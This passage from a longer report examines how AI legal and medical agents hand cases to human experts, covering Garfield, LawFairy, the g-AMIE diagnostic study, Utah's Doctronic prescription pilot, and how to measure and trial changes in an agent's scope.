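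The lawyer's legal knowledge usually won't help her notice an omission from the agent's summary, because the missing fact is usually about the tenant. If the summary gives the tenant's address as 123 Main Street and leaves out the house behind it, the lawyer will see nothing wrong, however carefully she reads. The best protection is to give her a second source. Before reading the agent's conclusions, she could spend a few minutes listening to the tenant tell the story in her own words, and then look for differences. The agent can help by linking each fact to the document or message it came from, so that the lawyer can check it in seconds. If the conversation is dropped to save her time once the summaries have been right for a while, nobody will notice when they start to go wrong.

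More links between AI systems would add to the risk. A legal aid office may use its own AI to sort incoming requests, and that system may shorten the agent's page before a lawyer sees it. The office should give the lawyer the original page along with its own summary.

### Who is responsible until the lawyer accepts

A request for help can sit unread while each side thinks the other has the case. Some recent designs for agents try to prevent this by recording who holds each task. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a draft standard from Brightbeam AI for work shared by people and agents. An agent that declines to decide something records this with a reason, such as missing evidence or a limit on its authority. The software can then tell a deliberate stop from a crash, and it passes the question to a person. To transfer a task, the sender proposes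 a handoff with a summary, the current status, the next action and any obstacles. The task changes hands only when the receiver accepts, and a permanent log records each step.

Another design, *A2H* (2026), concentrates on finding the right person. The agent uses a register to look up who is responsible and how best to reach them, instead of posting to a general channel. Before a critical action, it suspends itself until that person answers. In the example, the agent waits for an engineer's permission before it restarts a company's servers. Waiting makes sense there because the servers can keep running as they are, but in an eviction case it could lead to a default judgment. CHAP's short questions to a human are a better model for such cases, because they carry a time limit and a default action if nobody answers.

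Neither design comes with evidence that more cases reach an expert or that fewer go wrong. Two versions of the CHAP software pass the same technical tests, but its creators list studies of real use as future work. They also say the protocol can't protect against a person who approves something without reading it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, make the general point that a specification is evidence of what the messages mean, but not that anyone follows it or does the work competently. A log can prove that a lawyer accepted the case, for example, but not that anyone filed the answer.

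The log also doesn't determine who should be responsible in the meantime. The service that runs the agent should be responsible until a named lawyer expressly accepts responsibility.

Making the lawyer responsible as soon as the request arrives would be unfair and wouldn't work, although it would be simpler. She may be on holiday, acting for the landlord, or barred by her funder from helping. Zhu and colleagues mention the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which describes a person taking the blame for a system they could not control. A lawyer who hasn't opened the message has no control over what happens, and lawyers who faced that risk would sensibly refuse to take requests from agents. The tenant has the most at stake and makes every important decision, but she can't make a lawyer reply. She may also believe the matter is being handled, as some hotline callers did. Only the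 service knows the request is still open, when the deadline falls and which office to try next.

While it waits for help, the agent is responsible for continuing its safe work and for asking another office if the first doesn't reply. It shouldn't go beyond its scope because help is late. This leaves a gap when the next deadline is for something the agent may not do, such as replying to a request for admissions, so the service needs its own lawyer on call. A service that can't afford one should not take on cases with five-day deadlines.

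If a service takes on a duty whenever it helps someone, its owners may decide to help only people with easy cases, and the rest may get nothing. Going without help is risky, since half of the tenants without help in San Mateo lost by default. The duty therefore needs an end that the service can reach, though sending a request should never be enough. The duty could end when a lawyer accepts the case or when the tenant chooses to go on alone. If every office has refused, it could end once the service has told the tenant so in plain words, given her the finished papers, and left her enough days to file them.

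A time limit on replies would stop lawyers from holding up requests. If an office hasn't replied by the limit, the agent treats the silence as a refusal and moves on. With a week left, it can ask one office at a time, which wastes nobody's effort. With two days left, it should ask several at once and withdraw the other requests as soon as one accepts.

The acceptance has to specify what the lawyer is taking on. A lawyer who agrees to check one reply hasn't taken over the eviction, and if the record shows only "accepted", the agent may stop tracking the due date for the answer. The record should name one owner for every deadline, with the lawyer responsible for the reply and the service for everything else. After the lawyer takes over, she is responsible for her deadline, but the agent should keep checking the court's file because the tenant could lose the home if she misses it. If the due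 date is two days away and no filing has appeared, the agent should remind her, then call the service's own lawyer if she doesn't respond.

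## AI law firms with a licensed scope

The eviction agent described so far is hypothetical, but two law firms in England and Wales already use software for some stages of a case and human lawyers for others. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licensed Garfield in May 2025 and LawFairy in February 2026. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts, and LawFairy works out which UK visa or nationality route a person qualifies for.

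### Garfield, from reminder to courtroom

Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded Garfield with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Young's brother-in-law, a plumber, usually wrote off unpaid bills because pursuing them in court took too much time and money. Garfield acts only for claimants, and only on debts of up to £10,000, which go to the small claims court.

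The user uploads the unpaid invoice and any written contract. Garfield checks that the claim is in time and looks up public company records to see whether the debtor is solvent. The user then pays for one stage at a time:

| Stage | What Garfield does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Polite reminder | Drafts and sends it | £2 |
| Letter before action, a formal demand | Drafts and sends it, then drafts an answer to the debtor's reply | £7.50 |
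| Claim | Drafts the court papers and files them | £50 |
| Debtor's response | Applies for a default judgment, deals with an admission or answers a defence | Where possible, no more than a winner can recover from the debtor |
| Trial papers | Prepares witness statements, the bundle of documents and a written outline of the argument | As above |
| Hearing | Nothing. The client speaks, or a barrister does | The barrister's fee |

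The SRA described the main limits when it approved the firm. Garfield cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. It takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

The ban on case law does little harm, since small debt claims rarely depend on precedents and a barrister can add any that the trial needs. Client approval is a limited safeguard. A plumber can confirm that he fixed the boiler on 3 June and that nobody paid him, but he can't tell whether the court papers make a sound legal claim, so someone else has to check that. In 2025 Young told the Law Gazette that he was checking every output himself but planned to move to checking samples. By April 2026 a lawyer was still checking documents written by the language model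 before they went out, according to Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*.

Garfield keeps to its scope partly because Young and Long put a rule-based program in overall control. The program follows the court's procedure, and the language model works inside it. Young says in Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI* that some users have tried to bring other kinds of claim and were told Garfield could not help. A limit on the kind of case is easy to enforce this way because the system can apply it once, at the start.

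Legal IT Insider's *Garfield.Law* points out that the SRA regulates a law firm led by a solicitor, and that Young would have to answer for the firm's failures. The licence does not certify the software. Crispin Passmore, who used to run the SRA's reform programme, says in the same article that current legislation does not let the SRA authorise an AI to give legal advice. Most of what Garfield sells, such as reminder letters, does not need a licence.

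### The trial in Wandsworth

Garfield's first trial win came in 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, said a hospitality business owed her £7,000. Her claim rested on an oral agreement made in a Kensington bar some years earlier, according to her barrister's chambers, One Essex Court. The two sides disputed whether they had made an agreement and, if so, what its terms were. The business hired a solicitor and a barrister and counterclaimed.

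Taquidir used Garfield for all the work before the trial, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. Garfield produced the formal demand, the claim, the response to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026) reports that no human lawyer was involved in preparing the documents. This probably means only that no lawyer drafted them, given the checks Young described two months earlier.

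She then decided not to represent herself. Young called the clerks at One Essex Court, whom he knew from his years as a litigator, and got the names of some junior barristers. Taquidir chose Dominic Li, who was in his first year there, and Garfield instructed him. The hearing on 14 May lasted three hours. The judge took time to consider, then awarded Taquidir the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim.

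This was a warm handoff with a complete file, and the client decided to use an expert and chose which one. But it depended on the founder's contacts, so it would be hard to repeat for hundreds of clients. Young has said Garfield will eventually offer barristers as part of the service.

A counterclaim is a sensible point at which to hand a case to a human expert. Conventional firms are wary of counterclaims too, and Irwin Mitchell's *Commercial Debt Recovery (up to £100,000)* excludes them from its standard fees. Garfield kept the counterclaim in Taquidir's case within its scope. Taquidir told Computer Weekly, in *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, that the counterclaim was meant to intimidate her. According to Young, Taquidir could not afford lawyers, so a rule that made Garfield stop at the counterclaim might have ended her case.

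She paid Garfield about £400. *Court Claims*, the price list of the conventional firm Max Engel, gives £2,400 including tax for a debt of that size. The court charges a further £455 with either firm.

One win is little evidence of how good Garfield's preparation is. The judge had to decide whose account of a conversation to believe, and Li, who argued the case, called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise". The win also may not have depended on using a licensed service. An Oxford doctoral student with no legal training used AI to win a claim against the energy supplier SSE over a defunct meter (Rose, 2026, *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*).

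### Six hundred claims without a comparison group

Garfield says that users have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000 for them in just over a year, or about £830 per claim started. Almost all finished claims ended before a hearing, so the early stages have been used far more than the handoff to a barrister.

The totals don't show how much of the money Garfield was responsible for. Some debtors pay as soon as anyone sends a formal letter, and others would have paid eventually without one. Young's favourite example is a user who spent four minutes on the site, bought one letter for £7.50 plus tax and received about £7,000 within weeks. The user had expected a difficult debtor, so the letter may well have prompted the payment, but one written without Garfield might have worked too. Garfield already lets users choose between its own letterhead and theirs,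 and advises against a plain one because it believes the others have more impact. It could test that belief by assigning letterheads at random to users who don't mind which they get.

"Recovered or resolved" is also a vague measure. It could include a debt the user agreed to reduce, and the firm has not said how much its users claimed in total.

Nobody has measured the effect on the people Garfield's clients sue, either. Young argues that defendants benefit from receiving a properly presented claim instead of a muddled one, which is plausible for a company with a solicitor. But the firm's users include doctors chasing unpaid medical bills, and some of their patients may ignore the court papers and lose by default. Even if a patient had a good reason not to pay, the money would still count as a success in the total.

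### Why a debt claim is easier to automate than a tenant's defence

Long calls small debt claims "relatively closed problem spaces". The court lays down the steps, and each step has well-defined inputs and outputs. An eviction also follows fixed steps, though, so this can't be the whole explanation. The claimant's position in the case matters at least as much:

| | Business chasing a debt | Tenant facing eviction |
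|---|---|---|
| Time to begin | Usually six years | Ten court days in California |
| If the defendant does nothing | The business can win by default | The tenant can lose by default |
| Main evidence | An invoice, often a contract | The state of the home, how the papers arrived, what the landlord said |
| If the agent stops early | The business keeps its claim and can hire a lawyer | The tenant may lose without a hearing |
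| Usual worst result | An unpaid debt and some wasted fees | The loss of a home |

The second row is probably the most important. Garfield can easily move to the next stage if a debtor stays silent, but it is disastrous if an eviction agent's user does. Garfield's claimant can also stop after any stage and keep what has been achieved so far. If a £2 reminder gets the debtor to pay, the claimant needs nothing more, whereas a tenant gets little from a finished answer that nobody files.

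These advantages shrink when the other side fights back. Once Taquidir faced a counterclaim, she had deadlines to meet and money to lose, and her evidence was a disputed conversation, so her case was much closer to a tenant's.

Tenants can be claimants as well, and Young has named small claims over housing disrepair as a possible next area for Garfield. Another English service, Remedy Legal, has started with similar claims. It helps renters reclaim up to 12 or 24 months' rent from landlords without a proper licence and challenge deductions from their deposits, though it also offers help with evictions. Hilborne (2026), in *Platform eyes ABS licence in bid to plug advice gap for renters*, reports that over 800 tenants contacted it between January and September 2026, and that it referred more than 50 of them (roughly one in 16) to lawyers. These figures don't show how many of the others needed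 a lawyer, or how many of those referred got one.

Remedy tracks deadlines and sets up claims over WhatsApp, and about a quarter of its users read the site in a language other than English. It can refer people to around 20 partner organisations, half of them charities. Even so, it was recruiting an experienced housing lawyer to run cases itself and had applied to the SRA for a licence. If it succeeds, some of its tenants will be able to get a lawyer without moving to another organisation.

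### LawFairy and the limits of fixed rules

LawFairy's founder, Raj Panasar, a former corporate lawyer who learnt to code, wrote UK immigration law into a system of fixed rules. It always gives the same answer for the same facts and shows the reasoning. Generative AI helps with the interface but does not decide the legal result, so Panasar prefers not to call the product AI. He says in Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* that the system needs no ongoing supervision because immigration lawyers and others tested it thousands of times.

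LawFairy's scope ends earlier than Garfield's. For £149, a user gets an eligibility report covering more than 70 routes. Anyone who wants advice on what to do next pays a lawyer separately. In November 2026, the firm could refer people to 12 law firms and a handful of individual solicitors, according to *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026).

Users can bring in an adviser at any stage with one click, and the system also has built-in triggers for a handoff. It recommends getting advice sooner if it detects that someone is vulnerable, and it flags questions that no fixed rule can settle, such as whether officials will believe an applicant's story or whether refusing a visa would interfere too much with family life.

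The first person to complete a case this way was a Swiss man the firm calls Tony. An immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy identified the right one and put him in touch with a solicitor the same day. She found other unresolved problems, corrected the application and got him his visa in September.

The firm chose to publicise this case, so it can't show how often the system is right. It does show two ways a handoff can add value. The speed mattered because the client was already facing a refusal. The solicitor also worked on problems that choosing the right category had not solved. A client who stopped at the £149 report might not have known about them.

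Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, worries that a person's facts may fall under an exception that nobody wrote into the rules, and that the system may miss it. It would then give the same confident, well-explained but wrong answer to everyone in that position. Garfield's language model can fail less predictably, but a lawyer checks its documents. LawFairy relies on testing the rules beforehand, so it would need to keep comparing its reports with what solicitors and officials later decide.

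### Limited scope and legal practice in the United States

An American developer faces one set of rules governing when lawyers may do only part of a job, and another restricting what nonlawyers may do at all.

Most states allow unbundled legal services under rules based on the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(c), which lets a lawyer limit the scope of representation if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. Model rules have no force until a state adopts them, and some states have changed the wording.

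Both conditions have to hold, so a client cannot make an unreasonable limit acceptable by agreeing to it. The official comment on the rule gives the example of a short phone consultation, which is reasonable for general information about a common and fairly simple problem, but not if the call is too short to produce advice the client can rely on. The lawyer must also do the limited job competently. Informed consent requires the lawyer to explain the main risks and the reasonable alternatives, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

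The rule applies to lawyers, but it is a good test for an agent's scope. Suppose an agent drafts a tenant's answer and does nothing more. The limit may be reasonable if the tenant has a week left and the court accepts filings online. It is much less reasonable if the answer is due today and she can't get to the courthouse. Before starting, the agent should tell her what could go wrong at the stages it won't handle and where she might find someone to help with them. It should ask for consent again if her circumstances change.

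Rules against the unauthorised practice of law are harder to plan around, because states disagree about what the practice of law is. Stacey Marz, who administers Alaska's courts, said in a webinar reported by Thomson Reuters that there is no uniform definition. A common test is whether someone applies the law to a particular person's situation. Under that test, an agent could explain what a demurrer is but might break the law by telling a tenant to file one, even though that is the advice she most needs. An agent supervised by a law firm can do more, because the lawyer is the one practising law.

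By late 2026 some states had started to loosen these rules, without agreeing on how:

- **Colorado:** the office that regulates lawyers adopted a policy in September 2025 that gives low priority to prosecuting developers of legal-help tools, according to EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (2026).
- **Utah:** a committee of the Utah Supreme Court (2026) is working out which technology to regulate as legal practice. In March it noted that the court seemed interested in exemptions for AI and open to using disclaimers.
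- **Florida:** the state bar has proposed stricter guidance for lawyers. AI agents should never negotiate claims, question witnesses under oath before trial or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement, as Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports.

Florida's proposal sets a fixed limit on the stages an agent can handle, like the limits suggested for the eviction agent, but it is broad. Garfield's service includes help with settlements, and it may have to respond when a debtor asks for more time to pay. If the ban covered only agreeing to terms without a lawyer, an agent could still exchange proposals. But Florida's broader ban would do less damage there than it might elsewhere, because it applies to agents that lawyers use, so a lawyer is already there to take over.

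A court may soon clarify what the older laws mean for chatbots. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a case pending in federal court in Illinois. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he reminded her that she had signed a release. The insurer alleges that she then turned to ChatGPT, and it is suing OpenAI for practising law without a licence. The insurer relies on a statute from the 1800s about unlicensed individuals, though Kalish considers the 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services a more obvious fit.

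If the allegations are true, a drafting agent with a proper first stage would have asked whether she had signed a settlement, and stopped. But her opponent brought the lawsuit, not a client who received bad advice, and a regulator's promise not to prosecute would not protect a developer from that kind of suit.

### Whether compulsory handoffs protect clients or lawyers

Critics of these rules think lawyers are protecting their income. Lawyers largely write and enforce the rules on who may give legal help, and a compulsory handoff sends them paying work. It may also leave people who can't afford a lawyer without help. Most of the hotline callers told to hire a private lawyer never did, and a lawyer would have cost Taquidir about a third of the debt.

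Andrew Ferguson made a version of this argument as a member of the US Federal Trade Commission. In 2024 the commission settled a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Ferguson voted for the settlement, but Thomson Reuters reports he doubted that aggressively enforcing what he called lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built an accurate system or was honest about selling a less capable one.

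Defenders reply that clients usually can't judge legal work until it has failed, so somebody has to answer for it. In Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence to initiate and manage litigations after 'landmark' approval*, the solicitor David Enright asked whom clients could complain to if AI they had trusted with the work made a mistake. He added that software may miss other claims an experienced lawyer would spot. A solicitor has insurance and can lose the right to practise, whereas a start-up can close. DoNotPay is a reason not to trust companies' descriptions of what their products can do.

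This is a good argument for accountability, but it does not show that a lawyer must handle any particular stage. Garfield's clients have a regulated firm to complain to and an insurer behind it, yet most of them never speak to a lawyer. The firm can charge £7.50 for a letter because a few lawyers take responsibility for hundreds of cases. Enright also accepts that the alternative for many people is "no justice". A regulator concerned about redress could therefore require insurance and a named person in charge before it requires a handoff.

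England already allows some services with less protection than that. In November 2026 the government praised four companies for using AI to improve access to justice. Only one of them, LawFairy, was regulated (Rose, 2026, *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*). The others help with divorce, with employment disputes, and with explaining legal rights and preparing documents. English law reserves only certain kinds of legal work for authorised people, so a company can advise on an employment dispute without a licence. An American company doing the same could face prosecution in some states. Nobody has compared how clients fare under the two systems, which would be better evidence than either side now has.

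Young goes further than most critics. He told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to change what Garfield produces, and that a human check "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right about reminder letters, where a tired reviewer might introduce mistakes and the worst outcome is embarrassment. For court papers, a low rate of changes is weak evidence that checks are unnecessary. Reviewers may be missing errors, and if serious mistakes are rare, even an effective check will seldom find one. Young also has a commercial interest in dropping the checks. Garfield could support his claim by publishing how often lawyers change each kind of document, and what would have happened without those changes.

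The expert who takes over from an AI agent doesn't have to be a lawyer. In early 2024, South Carolina's Supreme Court let the state's NAACP, a civil rights organisation, train volunteers to advise tenants facing eviction. According to Pro Bono Institute's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*, the volunteers take a four-module course with tests, and lawyers supervise them. Their advice is free, so an agent could hand off a tenant who can't afford a lawyer to one of them. She would still need a lawyer for a trial, but the volunteer could go through the papers with her and help her decide what to do before the deadline.

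## Testing a boundary and moving it

Garfield's founder wants fewer human checks and Florida's bar wants agents to do less, but neither has measured what clients would gain or lose. Running two versions of a service side by side would measure this directly. Suppose an eviction agent stops whenever the landlord makes an offer. Its developer could let it answer offers for a randomly chosen half of its users and keep the limit for the rest. The eviction trials compared different amounts of help from lawyers in the same way. Two medical projects have tested parts of this, one with actors and the other with real patients.

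### An AI that takes the history and leaves the advice to a physician

AMIE is a Google system that questions patients and proposes diagnoses. A restricted version, g-AMIE, asks about symptoms and medical history but may not give the patient a diagnosis or suggest treatment. A second AI checks each reply for individual medical advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, g-AMIE writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

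In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases, which actors played in text chats. Two human groups did the same restricted job, one made up of 20 early-career physicians and the other of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. More experienced physicians reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and a third set of physicians rated the results.

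| Result | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| First diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI grader | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after review rated good | 68% | 35% | 43% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could handle five patients in the time three now take.

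The human groups had no practice at interviewing patients without advising them, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians. The study is therefore weak evidence that the AI beats physicians doing their ordinary job. It also doesn't test whether the boundary is in the right place, because every group worked under the same restriction.

Some of the results raise doubts about the boundary. The reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in about 7% of g-AMIE's cases and made it worse in 22%. The raters approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the cases. When they disapproved, it was usually because they thought the reviewer had not edited the notes properly. A further group, in which g-AMIE's message went straight to the actor without review, would have shown whether the review helped, and it couldn't have hurt anyone because the patients weren't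 ill.

Gaps in the interview are also a reason to keep the physician closer to the patient. Each case had ten warning signs that a good interviewer should ask about, and g-AMIE covered only 64% of them. The human groups did worse, at 40% and 52%. A reviewer who reads only the transcript and notes can't get the answers to the missed questions.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A Utah office can temporarily suspend state rules for a single company. Under such an arrangement, an AI system from the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in January 2026, according to TechTarget. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the original list of drugs the system could renew had 192 entries, for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

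The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), a signed contract despite its title. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The patient proves her identity, photographs the bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. Doctronic also checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription.

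A case can reach a physician in three ways. The AI must escalate if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can send any renewal back to a Doctronic physician, which is especially useful because it works even when neither the AI nor the patient has noticed a problem.

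The contract loosened the checks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state has since changed the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to the second phase separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. This is a clear improvement, since 250 prescriptions spread over 192 drugs is little more than one each. The state also removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (an ingredient in some headache pills).

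Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals but considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 65 recommended renewals that the first physician would not approve without more information, and about 87 escalations that physicians considered overly cautious.

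Agreement rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either of two physicians approved it. But the second physician looked at cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. A fairer check would also send a second physician some of the renewals the first had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgment, which may have influenced them. The company could ask physicians to decide a sample of cases before they see the AI's answer. The state has started an independent review.

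The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, after about three months, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents. This is only slightly reassuring, because a rare harm could easily not show up in so few cases. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most outcome measures for later phases.

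### What to measure

The contract's benchmarks for Doctronic are mostly rates of approval, agreement with physicians, technical success and escalation. The third phase adds patient satisfaction and speed. The company must also report any harm it learns of and review clinical outcomes once a year, but the benchmarks don't measure whether patients took their medicine or were healthier.

Using the approval rate as a benchmark also creates a bad incentive. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a company should gain nothing by escalating less, yet escalating less is an easy way to raise the approval rate. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That might spare many patients a pointless delay, but it could also let through renewals that a physician should have reviewed. Anyone who makes such a change should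 report both unnecessary escalations and mistaken approvals, before and after it.

For the eviction agent, a developer could collect these measures:

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Final outcome | The court's record, and a call six months later to ask where the tenant lives and what she paid |
| Completed handoffs | Cases that lawyers accepted and finished, as shares of all attempted handoffs |
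| Under-escalation | Lawyers read a random sample of the cases that the agent kept |
| Over-escalation | The lawyer who receives a case records whether it needed her |
| Harm | Missed deadlines, damaging admissions and breaches of privacy, including among people who stopped using the agent |
| Differences between groups | All of the above, by language and education |

Under-escalation is the hardest to find because no expert normally sees the cases that an agent keeps. Suppose the AI in Utah's third phase handles 1,000 renewals a month and five of them are dangerous. A random 5% sample has a 23% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 10% sample has a 41% chance. It would also help to check the file of every patient who ended up in hospital, or of every tenant who lost her home.

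User satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Many callers to the legal hotlines were satisfied even though they had lost or had taken no action. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, calls repeat use "off the charts", but people who take several drugs may return because they have several prescriptions to renew. The actors in the AMIE study preferred the AI for its listening and empathy, but they weren't ill, so a missed diagnosis couldn't have harmed them.

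Document quality is more useful because a bad enough document can lose the case, though a good one may change very little. San Mateo's tenants had nearly perfect answers, but most still lost their homes. Raters preferred g-AMIE's notes to those of both human groups, yet disapproved of half the decisions physicians made using g-AMIE's notes. A developer can use document scores to reject a bad model before launch, then use outcomes to decide whether to widen its scope.

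### How many people a test needs

Suppose 33% of tenants keep their homes with the agent's current scope, and the developer hopes that a wider scope will raise this to 50%. Trials commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. They also commonly use a two-sided 5% test, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the change makes no difference. With p₁ and p₂ as the two shares of good outcomes, the number of people needed in each group is about

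n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The number 7.85 comes from the chosen power and test. For a rise from 33% to 50%, the calculation is

n = 7.85 × (0.2211 + 0.25) / 0.17² ≈ 128.

| Good outcomes, current scope | Good outcomes, new scope | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 66% | about 32 |
| 33% | 50% | about 128 |
| 33% | 41.5% | about 500 |
| 33% | 38% | about 1,430 |

In the third row, only half of the handoffs reach a lawyer, so a gain of 17 points shrinks to 8.5. The developer then needs about four times as many people in the trial to detect it.

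Dropping a human check needs a different kind of trial, because the developer usually hopes to show that outcomes will be no worse, and a small trial that finds no difference can't show this. If half of the tenants do well with the check, ruling out a drop of more than five percentage points takes about 1,570 people per group, with the same power and confidence. A legal clinic could take years to see that many people, but an agent that handles 10,000 cases a year could enrol both groups in about four months. The developer would also have to keep the same model throughout, or record which version each person used.

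Even an AI agent has too few users for a trial to detect changes in very rare harms. Detecting a rise from one serious harm per 1,000 cases to two would take about 23,500 people per group, and the agent would cause the extra harm during the trial. For actions like accepting a settlement, a developer has to start with a fixed limit and look for safer ways to learn whether to move it, such as letting the agent draft a decision while a lawyer makes the real one.

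### Which limits a better model removes

Agents are still unreliable at some legal work. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about American law, with tools for searching the web and case law. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every requirement and its sources passed a check. In October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions fully correct.

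A model can often fail that test while getting most things right. If a question had five requirements and a model met each one 85% of the time, independently, it would meet all five only 44% of the time. Still, a tenant could lose because of the one point the agent got wrong.

The score covers only research, and other stages may be easier or harder. An agent that drafts answers for one county can work from a list of defences a lawyer has already checked, much as Garfield works without proposing case law. There is less evidence about whole cases. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks mostly test single exchanges without outside tools, and that the reliability of legal agents over many steps remains largely unknown. A developer therefore has to test each stage the agent will handle, including conversations with real users.

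Better models will probably raise these scores, but skill is only one reason for a limit:

| Reason for the limit | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The agent misses a defence | A better model, after testing |
| Authority | The agent may not speak in court | A change in the law, or a waiver |
| Access | The agent can't see the court's file | A connection to the court's records |
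| Accountability | Nobody would compensate a tenant for a mistake | Insurance and a named person in charge |
| The person's own capacity | The tenant is afraid, or can't get to court | Help from people, transport, more time |

Utah's programme gave Doctronic's AI system the authority to renew prescriptions without making it any better at the task. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically didn't allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The waiver may not settle the legal question, because a state can't waive federal law.

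Access to health records can matter more than an AI's ability to reason. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic's AI should be required to have the patient's existing record. If a patient doesn't remember that a blood test is overdue, a model that relies on her memory will miss it, however well it reasons.

In Utah, a licensed physician's name is on every renewal, Doctronic must insure itself or buy malpractice cover, and patients keep their right to sue. But in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic, the state agreed not to discipline a physician who is the named prescriber merely for relying on the AI, if she has no direct contact with the patient. That physician has less to lose if she approves renewals carelessly, so patients depend more on the company's own checks.

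A developer should write down the reason for each limit and what would justify removing it. Otherwise someone may see a high test score and drop a handoff that existed because the tenant was frightened. Or a service could keep paying lawyers to check routine letters for accuracy long after the agent had become more accurate than they were.

### Widening now or waiting for outcomes

The argument for moving quickly is that people are already going without help. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failing to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting it accounts for about 30% of the problem. These figures come from a company selling a proposed solution, and they don't show how many deaths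 AI renewals would prevent. But reports of AI mistakes won't include patients who run out of pills while waiting for a physician, just as an agent's error rate won't include the tenants it turns away.

Waiting also makes the evidence less relevant, because models improve quickly. By the time a two-year trial ends, the developer will probably have replaced the model studied.

Utah has continued to expand what AI may prescribe. A second company, Legion Health, may use AI to renew some psychiatric drugs, but the AI must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a third company, Nolla Health, may use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Nolla's AI can prescribe only approved treatments applied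 to the skin, and it doesn't cover severe acne. Physicians approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 500 daily after the AI has issued them, and then check a weekly sample. Acne is a sensible place to test first prescriptions because most mistakes with a skin cream show up soon and the patient can stop using it.

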